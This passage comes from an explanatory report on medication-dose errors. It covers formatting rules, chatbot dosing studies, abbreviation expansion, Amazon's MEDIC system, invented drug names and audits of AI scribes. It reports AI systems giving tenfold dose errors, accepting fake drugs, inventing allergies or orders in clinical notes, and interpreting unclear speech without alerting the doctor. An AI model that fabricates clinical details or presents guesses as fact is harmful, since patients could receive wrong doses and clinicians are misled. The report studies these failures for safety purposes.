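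A few lines of ordinary code can remove trailing zeros after a decimal point, add the missing zero to a naked decimal and replace U with "units". This is more reliable than instructing the language model to follow the rule, but the code still needs testing. Code that strips every final zero would turn 10 mg into 1 mg, and code that runs over a whole clinical note would change laboratory results, where the zeros are meaningful.

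When the output goes to another program, a trailing zero does no harm in a numeric field, because a computer treats 1.0 and 1 as the same number. But punctuation can cause errors if the dose arrives as text. ISMP recommends commas in large doses but notes that some countries use a comma as the decimal point. Software set up for one of those countries could read "1,500 units" as one and a half units. The safest approach is to send the number and the unit in separate fields and have the final program format the dose for its reader.

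### When AI reads an old or spoken dose

Formatting rules for new orders don't change the records that hospitals already have. An AI system that reads a scanned chart has to interpret the same "U" abbreviations and faint decimal points that a human reader would.

*Weight-based medication errors in children* (2022), a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes an overdose of dalteparin, a blood thinner, in a four-year-old girl. A handwritten ward-round entry could be read as either "1000/kg" or "100U/kg". The correct dose was 100 units per kilogram. Software that chose the first reading could produce "1,000 units/kg", which would satisfy every formatting rule, including those for the comma, the space and the full word "units", but be ten times too high.

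As with other misread handwriting, the tidy output hides the doubt, so the software should leave the dose unresolved and show the original entry.

Speech creates a similar problem. A 2012 Patient Safety Solutions article warns that a listener can mistake 18 for 80 and suggests repeating the number one digit at a time, as "one-eight". Fifteen and fifty are just as easy to confuse. If software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it will write 50 mg, which is correctly formatted but more than three times the intended dose. The number will look normal to a doctor who glances at the screen, so having the software read it back as "five-zero" would be a better check than displaying it.

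### When AI works out the dose

A language model can also recall or calculate a dose itself. The rule about trailing zeros doesn't prevent errors in that step, because a correctly formatted dose can still be wrong.

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on three difficult dosing questions between July and September 2025. The questions were about two antibiotics, cefepime and meropenem, in an adult and two children whose kidneys were failing. Six investigators each asked every chatbot all three questions and compared the answers with doses the team had agreed on after reviewing the literature.

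On average, 63% of the advice matched. Scores ranged from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for clinicians and trained on medical literature.

The answers also changed when the same person asked again. The investigators measured the gap between the lowest and highest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest, so a range of 200 mg to 2,000 mg counts as 900%. The average gap was 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT. The largest gap was 1,000%, meaning the highest dose was eleven times the lowest.

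One answer contained a tenfold error. For a 10 kg two-year-old on continuous dialysis who needed meropenem, Claude recommended a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg a day and said this equalled 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Dividing the daily dose by 10 kg and 24 hours gives 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour.

The daily dose was also wrong, at 32 to 40 mg per kilogram instead of the researchers' 80 to 120. A nurse who followed the daily total would give less than half the recommended amount, and one who programmed a pump with the hourly rate would give about three times the top of the recommended range. Neither the daily total nor the hourly rate has a trailing zero or a naked decimal.

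Hambrick and colleagues worry that equations make such answers more convincing. ChatGPT used equations describing how the body handles the drug in 83% of its answers. The investigators judged all of these equations appropriate, yet only half of ChatGPT's advice matched theirs. OpenEvidence never used such equations, and its advice best matched the investigators'. It cited real, relevant sources every time, which suggests that finding a published dose worked better than deriving one.

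The study tested free versions of models that are now more than a year old, and it used only three cases, in an area where experts often disagree. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how often current models get ordinary doses wrong. The meropenem example does show that a model can make a tenfold error without breaking any rule about how to write the number.

Conventional software can also add a digit to a dose. Patient Safety Solutions noted in 2021 that, after a Windows upgrade that year, the system at several Australian hospitals began repeating the last digit of doses, so that 17 mg became 177 mg.

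It is safer for the model to find the recommended dose per kilogram in a trusted reference and for ordinary code to multiply it by the patient's weight. Hambrick and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which models give clinicians easier access to dosing references instead of inventing recommendations. The code will multiply correctly, but the result will still be wrong if the weight or the dose per kilogram is wrong.

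### A child's dose from start to finish

The dalteparin case that HSIB investigated shows where each kind of protection would apply. Felicity, the four-year-old, had a blood clot in her leg. Her specialists agreed on 100 units per kilogram twice a day, in line with the national children's formulary. She weighed 15.2 kg, so a junior doctor correctly calculated 15.2 × 100 = 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500 to make it easier to measure.

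The doctor then opened the electronic prescribing system and chose a prefilled syringe from a list for adults. The software filled in that syringe's full dose, 15,000 units. He meant to change it to 1,500 but didn't. Felicity received ten times the intended dose on five occasions over a weekend, and a scan then showed a new bleed in her brain.

The hospital had tried to set up a children's version of the order. A pharmacist told HSIB that her team couldn't approve it because the software could not determine how to round a dose that fell between two options. The system had a calculator, but it required a weight, which nobody had entered, and the doctor had never heard of anyone using it. It also had no alert for an excessive dose of dalteparin. The pharmacist who reviewed the order normally recalculated doses by hand, but that day she was short of time and didn't. She noticed the "15" without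 realising that the order was for 15,000.

The table compares three protections against that error and four other errors that could affect the same prescription. The recalculation multiplies the dose per kilogram by the recorded weight. Suppose the maximum-dose limit blocks any dose above 150 units per kilogram, which is 2,280 units for Felicity.

| Error | Format rule | Recalculation | Maximum-dose limit |
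|---|---|---|---|
| The adult dose of 15,000 units stays in the order | No effect | Catches it | Catches it if the software has her weight |
| Someone reads "100U/kg" as 1,000 per kilogram and orders 15,200 units | Prevents it, because the note would say "100 units/kg" | Catches it if the checker goes back to the original plan | Catches it |
| The label says "1500.0 units" and a nurse reads 15,000 | Prevents it | Catches it if the nurse recalculates before giving the dose | Misses it, because the order in the software is correct |
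| The doctor types 150 units instead of 1,500 | No effect | Catches it | Misses it, because the dose is too low |
| Someone records her weight of 33.5 pounds as 33.5 kg and orders 3,350 units | No effect | Misses it, because the calculation uses the same wrong weight | Misses it, because her limit rises to 5,025 units |

Recalculating the dose is the most effective check here, and it is how the real error was found. A nurse noticed an unfamiliar box of dalteparin in the medicine cupboard, thought about it during her break and recalculated the dose using the formulary. Hospitals can't count on someone noticing, which is a good reason to have the software calculate the total automatically for every weight-based order.

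The limit works only if it suits the patient. A syringe containing 15,000 units is an adult product, so a single maximum for all patients might have allowed Felicity's order. Even a sensible limit can miss errors with insulin, because some patients need a few units and others need more than 100. If someone reads 4U as 40, the result is within the range that many adults take.

Careful arithmetic will not correct the wrong weight in the last row. To prevent that error, ISMP recommends that software accept weights only in kilograms (or grams for very small babies) and warn staff when a weight is implausible for the patient's age. A weight of 33.5 kg for a four-year-old should trigger that warning before anyone calculates a dose.

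## What happens when software interprets abbreviations and drug names?

A doctor treating the woman with rheumatoid arthritis might write "MTX 10 mg weekly". MTX stands for methotrexate, but people have misread it as mitoxantrone, a chemotherapy drug. Patient-safety organisations responded to errors like this by telling doctors to stop using the abbreviations. Software can now let doctors write shorthand and expand it automatically instead. The expansion is usually right, but when it is wrong, the tidy text hides the ambiguity of the original, as it does with misread handwriting.

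### Why abbreviations fail

Some abbreviations have several meanings, and others look like something else when the handwriting is poor or the spacing is tight. These five entries from the ISMP list include both kinds.

| Shorthand | What the writer meant | What a reader took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| nitro drip | An infusion of nitroglycerin | An infusion of nitroprusside, a different blood-pressure drug |
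| AZT | Zidovudine, an HIV drug | Azithromycin or aztreonam (both antibiotics), or azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system |
| MS or MSO4 | Morphine sulfate | Magnesium sulfate |
| HCTZ | Hydrochlorothiazide, for high blood pressure | Hydrocortisone, a steroid |
| q.d. | Every day | q.i.d., four times a day |

A handwritten Z can look like a 2, so "HCTZ50 mg" (hydrochlorothiazide) can be misread as "HCT250 mg", and HCT is an abbreviation for hydrocortisone. "Nitro" is ambiguous even when typed, because it could mean nitroglycerin or nitroprusside, both of which are given by drip. A colleague on the same ward probably knows which one the doctor uses, but a pharmacist in another building may not.

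In *The Impact of Abbreviations on Patient Safety* (2007), Luigi Brunetti and colleagues analysed 643,151 errors that American health facilities had reported over three years and attributed 4.7% to abbreviations. The abbreviation q.d. alone accounted for 43% of those. Incident reports probably miss this kind of error especially often, since a nurse who confidently misreads an abbreviation doesn't know there is an error to report.

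Misunderstanding looks much more common when researchers test people directly. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites a Sydney study that took six common abbreviations from one hospital's discharge letters and asked local family doctors what they meant. Up to 47% of the doctors got them wrong, even with the surrounding text. Not all of these misunderstandings would lead to a medication error, but family doctors often continue the treatment that a discharge letter describes.

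Bans have not made abbreviations rare. The same discharge-letter paper cites American inspectors' findings of frequent non-compliance with the official "Do Not Use" list, and an Australian study in which 99% of 802 letters contained abbreviations. Most of those abbreviations would be allowed under any ban, since the official lists cover only the worst ones. In Brazil, *Risk factors for medication errors in the electronic and manual prescription* found inappropriate abbreviations or acronyms in every prescription at a site that had no standard list. The risk was higher in handwritten prescriptions than in electronic ones. Even ISMP concedes that a hospital is very unlikely to forbid all abbreviations, and it asks staff who are unsure of one to check with whoever wrote it.

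### Drug names that look or sound alike

Writing a drug's full name doesn't help if the name resembles another one. The antidepressant Brintellix went on sale in the United States in 2013, two years after regulators approved Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. Over the next 21 months, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 50 reports of people confusing the two, according to *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors* (LASA stands for "look-alike, sound-alike"). The FDA issued a warning in 2015, and in 2016 the manufacturer renamed the antidepressant Trintellix.

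Renaming a drug is slow and expensive, so hospitals more often use Tall Man lettering, which capitalizes the letters that differ between similar names to draw the reader's eye to them. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, becomes hydrOXYzine, and hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, becomes hydrALAZINE.

The evidence that Tall Man letters prevent drug mix-ups is mixed. In a 2004 laboratory study by Ruth Filik and colleagues, people looking for a particular drug among similar packs made fewer mistakes when the labels used Tall Man letters. But when Wenjun Zhong and colleagues (2016) examined nine years of records from 42 American children's hospitals, they found no clear fall in potential mix-ups after the hospitals were encouraged to adopt the style. The results may differ because people in the laboratory knew they were looking for a name, while a tired nurse may not be looking closely. Mix-ups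 may also have been too rare, or the hospitals' adoption too patchy, for the records to show a modest benefit.

Capital letters in a drug name can't correct a choice that a person or program has already made. If a program picks hydroxyzine when the doctor meant hydralazine, the label will show the wrong name, hydrOXYzine, correctly capitalized.

### How software expands shorthand

The simplest way for software to expand abbreviations is with a lookup table that replaces each one with a single phrase. This works for "po" (by mouth) but not for "MS", which can mean morphine sulfate, multiple sclerosis or mental status. Language models can use the surrounding words to choose between these meanings.

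For the influential 2022 paper *Deciphering Clinical Abbreviations with a Privacy Protecting Machine Learning System*, Google researchers led by Alvin Rajkomar replaced full medical phrases in ordinary web pages with their abbreviations, then trained a model to restore the originals. This gave them plenty of training examples without using any patient's records. The model correctly expanded 97.6% of abbreviations, compared with 88.7% for board-certified physicians.

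That is an impressive score, but it still means about one abbreviation in 40 is wrong. The average also counts all abbreviations equally, although an error in a drug name or dosing frequency can do far more harm than one in the name of a clinic.

General-purpose models can now rewrite a whole note in plain language and expand its shorthand. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) translated 63 notes from German outpatient clinics into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them for patients. They instructed the model to include only information that the note stated explicitly.

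One note contained "Escitalopram 20mg n3". In Germany, N3 is a code for a large pack, but the model wrote that the patient took the antidepressant three times a day, which would be 60 mg a day, three times the usual maximum. The error shows how software that expands abbreviations can fail on one that is rare in its training data, though the model was already old when the paper came out, and a German pack code in an English note is an unusually hard test.

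### How Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC works

Amazon Pharmacy took a more restrictive approach with MEDIC, short for "medication direction copilot". *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how MEDIC turns a prescriber's instruction into suggested directions for the patient. A pharmacy technician can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion, and a pharmacist then checks the result.

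If a prescriber writes "1 tab po qd for pain", MEDIC first applies hundreds of fixed rules, based on pharmacists' knowledge, to correct typing errors and turn jargon into ordinary English. A small language model then labels the dose (one tablet), the route (by mouth), the frequency (once daily) and any extra information (for pain). Because this model labels text rather than writing it, it can mislabel a word but can't add a dose that isn't in the direction.

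Finally, ordinary code puts the parts in a fixed order and checks them against a catalogue of medicines. The prescriber left out the verb, so the code adds "take" from the catalogue, producing "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain". For a chewable tablet, it could add "chew".

MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of five checks fails:

- The extracted parts conflict with the catalogue, for example if the verb is "apply" and the medicine is a tablet.
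- A part has more than one value, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night.
- There is a dose but no verb, for a medicine that needs one.
- The frequency is missing.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

MEDIC handles missing details sensibly. The product usually determines whether a patient should chew or swallow a tablet, so software can safely fill that in. But only the prescriber knows how often this patient should take it, so MEDIC leaves a missing frequency to a person.

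The checks can't catch every wrong direction. If a doctor writes "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate, MEDIC is designed to extract exactly what the doctor wrote. "Take 4 tablets by mouth once daily" has a verb, a dose, a route and a frequency, so it passes unless the catalogue specifies a weekly schedule.

### How well MEDIC performed

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two other approaches on 1,200 prescriptions. One was T5, an older language model that they trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and pharmacist-approved directions. The other was Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023 that they prompted with up to ten examples. Human reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them.

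T5 produced 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC, and the best version of Claude produced 4.38 times as many. Claude's errors were also more dangerous. In one case it added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could kill a patient. Amazon kept the underlying error rates confidential, so we can't tell from the ratios whether MEDIC was wrong once in 20 prescriptions or once in 2,000.

Pais and colleagues also found that T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC on the prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC did better overall because it made no suggestion roughly 20% of the time, while T5 still produced directions for those harder prescriptions and often got them wrong. T5's confidence scores stayed high when its answers were bad, so they didn't help identify the errors.

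The comparison slightly favors MEDIC because it counts a prescription that MEDIC declines as error-free, even though a technician must then type the directions and may make a mistake. But the technician at least knows that the software has not done the work. Amazon rounded the 20% figure to the nearest multiple of 20, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

Standard measures of translation quality rated T5 slightly above MEDIC, even though MEDIC was the better system. These measures score how closely a sentence matches a reference, so a direction that says "every 12 hours" instead of "every 4 hours" still scores almost perfectly. Similarly, Mohsen Bayati, the Stanford professor who worked on MEDIC, says in Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* that language models incur only a small penalty during training for changing "weekly"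 to "daily".

After Amazon began using MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. The count includes only near misses that a pharmacist catches, so it would fall if technicians made fewer errors or if pharmacists began to trust the tidier directions and missed more. I expect fewer technician errors explain most of the drop, but I can't separate the two effects from this figure.

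MEDIC can also compare what a technician types with what the prescriber wrote and flag any difference. On 795 past errors that pharmacists had caught, it flagged 95.1%. It did less well in daily use, which Pais and colleagues attributed to unpredictable human behaviour, system limits and poor data. The test contained only known errors, so it didn't measure how often the software would flag directions that a technician had typed correctly.

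MEDIC handled only electronic prescriptions with a single dose and schedule. These made up more than 98% of Amazon's directions, but the rest, such as those with a dose that changes between morning and night, carry a higher risk of error.

### When a guess looks like a fact

A ban on abbreviations keeps ambiguous terms out of the record, because a doctor who follows it writes "zidovudine" instead of "AZT". Software that expands abbreviations has to interpret the ambiguous term after the doctor has written it. If it changes "AZT" to "azathioprine", the record contains a guess that looks exactly like something the doctor wrote.

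The best argument for expanders is that people guess too, and often badly. Google's model did better than the physicians, and nearly half of the Sydney family doctors misread some common abbreviations. Replacing their guesses with better ones could well reduce total errors.

But different people make different errors. If "AZT" stays in the record, a nurse may misread it while a pharmacist reads it correctly, and their disagreement can expose the mistake. If software wrongly expands it to "azathioprine", everyone who reads the record makes the same mistake. The software therefore has to be considerably more accurate than a typical reader to make up for removing those later chances to catch an error, and nobody seems to have measured how much more accurate.

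### Do models notice a drug that doesn't exist?

A misspelled or misread name may not belong to any drug. The safe response is to say so, but a language model may treat the name as real and describe what the drug does.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how ten models interpret invented drug names. Many generic names have an ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. The researchers created names like "dimicillin" by attaching real endings to meaningless beginnings, and compared these with complete nonsense such as "dimiglimto". They asked the models what each drug was and whether it worked for a particular condition.

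The models accepted invented names with real drug endings more readily than complete nonsense, and some treated "tablecillin" as a medicine. Two small models with extra medical training were among the worst, often accepting invented drugs and nonsense as well as real drugs. Asking models to reason step by step made them more cautious, but they recognised slightly fewer real drugs. The test did not include any company's strongest model, so the newest systems may do better.

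Mo and colleagues also measured how much models rely on the endings of real drug names. Suppose a model gives the correct definition of ampicillin a probability of 90% when it sees the real name, 70% when the beginning is replaced with nonsense, and 10% when the whole name is replaced. The real name raises the probability by 80 percentage points over nonsense, and the ending alone raises it by 60, so the ending's score is 60/80, or 0.75.

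Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, relied mainly on the ending of the name to interpret 206 of 653 drugs, and on the full name for 157. It favoured the right definition about 93% of the time in both groups, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model recognised the drug or only its ending. This matters when two drugs share an ending but differ in dose or side effects, and models in the study sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another.

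Models may mistake a name for a drug even when it lacks a medical ending. Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, found that models mistook the names of Pokémon, which are video game characters, for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. Most Pokémon names don't sound much like medicines, so their place in the list was presumably enough to mislead the models.

Models also accept other kinds of invented medical detail. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 medical queries that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reported that one chatbot described the fictitious Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

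Adding one line to warn the model that the information might be inaccurate reduced the average error rate across the models from 66% to 44%. That is a reduction of about a third, although Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a senior researcher who put it at nearly half. The warning still leaves too many errors to replace looking the name up.

### Does a brand name change the answer?

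Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so swapping one name for the other shouldn't change a model's medical advice. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in medical exam questions, and physicians checked that the questions still made sense. Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the larger models, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%.

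The larger models matched brands to generics more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so not knowing the names doesn't explain the drop. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some of the questions, most of which use generic names. If so, the drop reflects inflated exam scores as much as difficulty with brand names, and it may not carry over to a real patient's chart. The models are also more than two years old.

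*When helpfulness backfires* later reported a similar gap between knowing a fact and using it. The experiment gave models requests that made sense only if a brand and its generic were different drugs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests, even though they could match brand and generic names almost perfectly.

Software can avoid much of this problem by converting every drug name to its active ingredient before passing it to a model. RxNorm, a public database from the US National Library of Medicine, links brands to ingredients, so the software can look up the ingredient rather than infer it.

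### Show the original, ask the prescriber or restrict the output

As with handwriting, the simplest remedy is to display the original beside the software's version. A pharmacist who sees "AZT" next to "azathioprine" has a chance to question the expansion, though reading the expansion first may make it seem like the obvious meaning. Showing both versions does little for patients, because they can't be expected to check "n3" against "three times a day".

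Restricting the software's output to products in a drug database is a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It would block dimicillin, as well as products that don't exist. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o which forms various drugs come in, and it invented an average of 1.14 forms per drug. But a database check can't settle what AZT means, because zidovudine, azithromycin, azathioprine and aztreonam are all in the database. The dose sometimes helps, since 300 mg twice a day is a standard dose of zidovudine and far too much azathioprine.

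A database can even make matters worse if the software must always choose the nearest match, because it will then replace a misspelled or invented name with the name of a real drug. The software needs to be able to return no match.

When two meanings remain plausible, the best remedy is to ask the prescriber, because only the prescriber can supply information that isn't on the page. T5's misplaced confidence suggests that a model's own certainty is a poor guide to when to ask, and that fixed conditions are more dependable, such as MEDIC's check for a missing frequency or a list of known ambiguous abbreviations. If the software asks about every "po", doctors will learn to click through the questions, as they did with the overdose alerts in San Francisco.

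It is also easier to clarify an abbreviation while the doctor is still typing and can answer in a second. A pharmacist who phones hours later interrupts the doctor, who may have to reopen the chart. The hospital software in the discharge-letter study prompted authors to expand their abbreviations as they wrote, and they used fewer as a result. A prescribing system could similarly offer "zidovudine" and "azathioprine" when a doctor types "AZT", and save only the name the doctor picks. The doctor could still pick the wrong name, but the software would no longer have to interpret the abbreviation.

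## What do AI scribes get wrong about medicines?

In tests, AI scribes have recorded the wrong drug, halved a dose, invented an allergy and left medicines out of the notes they draft. Hospitals guard against mistakes in spoken orders by having the listener read the order back to the person who gave it. Doctors who use a scribe usually read the draft to themselves instead, which makes some of these errors easier to miss.

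### How read-back works

Doctors give spoken orders by telephone, in emergencies and during sterile procedures, when they can't type. In *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, 37 of 58 errors in giving medicines involved spoken orders, though spoken orders are common in intensive care.

People mishear doses in other ways besides confusing similar pairs such as fifteen and fifty. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a doctor who prescribed 530 mg of phenobarbital after a patient said she took five 30 mg tablets. In another case, a nurse heard 5 mg of the antibiotic gentamicin as 500 mg, and staff used seven adult vials to give a premature baby that dose. The baby's kidneys kept working normally.

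In a read-back, the nurse writes the order down and reads it aloud, and the doctor confirms or corrects it. NursingCenter's *Verbal Order Errors Continue* reports that the Joint Commission requires staff to read the order back rather than repeat it, but that they often don't read it back. Repeating an order from memory checks only whether the nurse heard it correctly, while reading it from the page also checks whether she wrote it down correctly.

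The method depends on the doctor's memory. *Communication of medication orders by telephone* (Koczmara, Jelincic and Perri, 2006) points out that only the person who gave the order can confirm that it matches what they intended, and that this gets harder as time passes.

The evidence for read-back is favourable but thin. *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero*, a 2006 announcement from Cincinnati Children's Hospital, describes a test on ward rounds. Researchers found errors in about 9% of 70 orders that junior doctors had entered, including two wrong drugs. After the junior doctors began reading orders back, none of the 75 orders checked contained an error. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still have been as high as 4%.

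A larger study, *Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors* (Mailman, Betcher and Semchuk, 2017), compared 52 ward rounds with read-back and 72 without in two intensive care units in Regina, Canada. At least one order needed correcting after 21% of the rounds with read-back and 76% of those without. Reading back took an average of 34 seconds per patient. But the senior doctors chose when to use read-back, and one pharmacist collected all the data, so more careful doctors or the pharmacist's expectations may explain part of the difference.

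Read-back can fail when the wrong order sounds like the right one. Koczmara and colleagues describe a nurse who took a telephone order for the opioid fentanyl at "50 to 100" micrograms an hour and wrote down 5,200. She said she had read the order back several times, but the anaesthetist probably heard "fifty-two hundred" as "fifty to hundred". The error was found when a pharmacist questioned the dose and phoned the anaesthetist. Reading back each digit, "five, two, zero, zero", would have exposed it earlier.

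### From speech to note

With an AI scribe, software listens instead of a nurse. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe the scribe at their Amsterdam hospital. A smartphone records the consultation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model drafts a structured note from the transcript. The draft appears in the patient's record 15 to 60 seconds after the recording ends, sometimes with suggested orders. The doctor then reviews and signs the note.

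An error can start in the recording, because patients mumble and doctors may read the label on a box without saying the drug's name aloud. Speech recognition can also mistake one word for another. Meijer and de Jong's scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". A cardiologist will probably notice both mistakes, but may miss one that substitutes another real drug.

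The language model causes a different kind of error because it has to select, condense and rearrange what people said. For example, a note usually has a field for allergies, and Healthcare Dive reports that scribes sometimes invent information to fill such a field when nobody discussed the subject. It also reports that scribes interpret unclear speech without alerting the doctor, whereas a human note-taker would be more likely to ask.

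Access to the patient's record can prevent some of these errors. If a patient mentions only a "diuretic", Meijer and de Jong's scribe can look up the prescription and write "furosemide 20 mg once daily". They found that the scribe's notes improved as it received more of the record, though they gave no figures.

### An audit of three scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed audits of commercial scribes. It tested three unnamed products on the same 142 consultations. 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were American clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote, most of them with details that scribes tend to get wrong. One product produced two notes per consultation, bringing the total to 565.

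The researchers used AI models to look for errors. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, usually looking for one type of mistake at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject an alleged error if they could reasonably defend the note. When the two disagreed, a third model decided.

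This left 618 confirmed findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Several findings often described the same mistake, so the researchers estimated about 265 distinct errors.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. Some notes left out an allergy status that the doctor had asked about and the patient had given, even though the same note recorded a new prescription. Others had the wrong drug or dose:

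- A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note said 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose.
- A patient took ibuprofen for period pain. The note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
- A doctor prescribed Cetraben, a moisturising cream. The note recorded cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.
- A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the recording was inaudible at that point. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

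Other notes recorded options as decisions. One doctor discussed two antibiotics as alternatives, but the note listed both as prescriptions. A patient who took both would get an unnecessary drug, with its own side effects and interactions.

Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed findings. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21, and a clinician who had no part in the study agreed with all 12. They also saw 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and judged all of them genuine. This suggests the AI reviewers were strict, although clinicians may also tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

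We can't infer from the 31.3% figure how often scribes make mistakes in ordinary clinics. None of the products had access to a patient's record, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a clinic's system would normally supply. Without those errors, the figure falls to 24.8%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since 43% of notes from the British recordings had a confirmed error, compared with 18% of those from the scenarios with planted traps. No doctor wrote notes on the same consultations, so the audit can't show whether scribes are worse than doctors.

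### Why one audit can give very different error rates

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on the reviewer's instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, again under a more lenient instruction. They told it to keep any error, even a minor or arguable one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

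| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The change from 9.3% to 79.0% is so large because most of the possible errors were debatable. For example, a doctor might tell a patient to take a tablet with food, and the note might leave this out. A strict reviewer could reject this as an error because the advice was too minor to record, while a lenient reviewer would count it because a careful doctor might add the advice before signing.

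The standard also affects which kinds of error an audit finds. The strict reviewers confirmed 32% of the possible errors in doses and measurements, because a wrong dose is hard to defend. They confirmed only 6% of possible omissions, partly because they had to judge whether the missing fact mattered and partly because they didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. They confirmed 4.5% of the possible cases where the scribe recorded an option as a decision. Strict audits are therefore better at counting wrong doses than missing medicines or overstated plans.

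Two published error rates can therefore differ widely even if the scribes are equally good. A hospital comparing products needs to test them on the same consultations, with the same reviewers and instructions.

### Ontario's test of 20 systems

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the province had chosen AI scribes for doctors to buy. Evaluators had found that 12 of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made up information, such as a referral or blood test that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

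Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for the vendor's presence in Ontario. Accuracy also had no minimum mark, so a system could score zero for it at that stage and still win approval.

The result doesn't mean that scribes get 60% of prescriptions wrong, because the evaluators gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings. One indistinct drug name could account for many of the 12 failures. The vendors also produced their notes offline. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. If any did, their systems may perform worse in practice.

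Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors occurred during the government's review of the scribes, not while doctors were using them with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The test found no harm to patients, but all 20 systems were later approved, so doctors could buy products that had recorded the wrong drug in the province's test. The auditor recommended that the software require users to confirm they have reviewed each note.

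### How often do scribes leave things out?

Other researchers have found that omissions are more common than the wrong drugs and invented details that stand out in the Ontario test and in Fox and colleagues' audit. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), researchers and junior doctors acted out scripts based on 11 real appointments while one of two commercial scribes listened. The junior doctors then found 127 errors in 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

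Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may also be the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can recognise a wrong drug because its name is on the screen, but has to remember the conversation to notice that a drug is missing. This is harder at the end of a clinic, after several other patients.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined real appointments at a California health system in 2024. Thirty-one physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe rated 356 of their own notes. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes and fabrications in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One of these notes included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another included an incorrect instruction to continue the current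 dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

The physicians relied on memory, so they probably missed some omissions for the reason Biro and colleagues give. But they also used a broad definition of an omission, which could include anything they would have put in the note themselves. Fox and colleagues found confirmed omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported. The two studies used such different methods that the agreement may be a coincidence.

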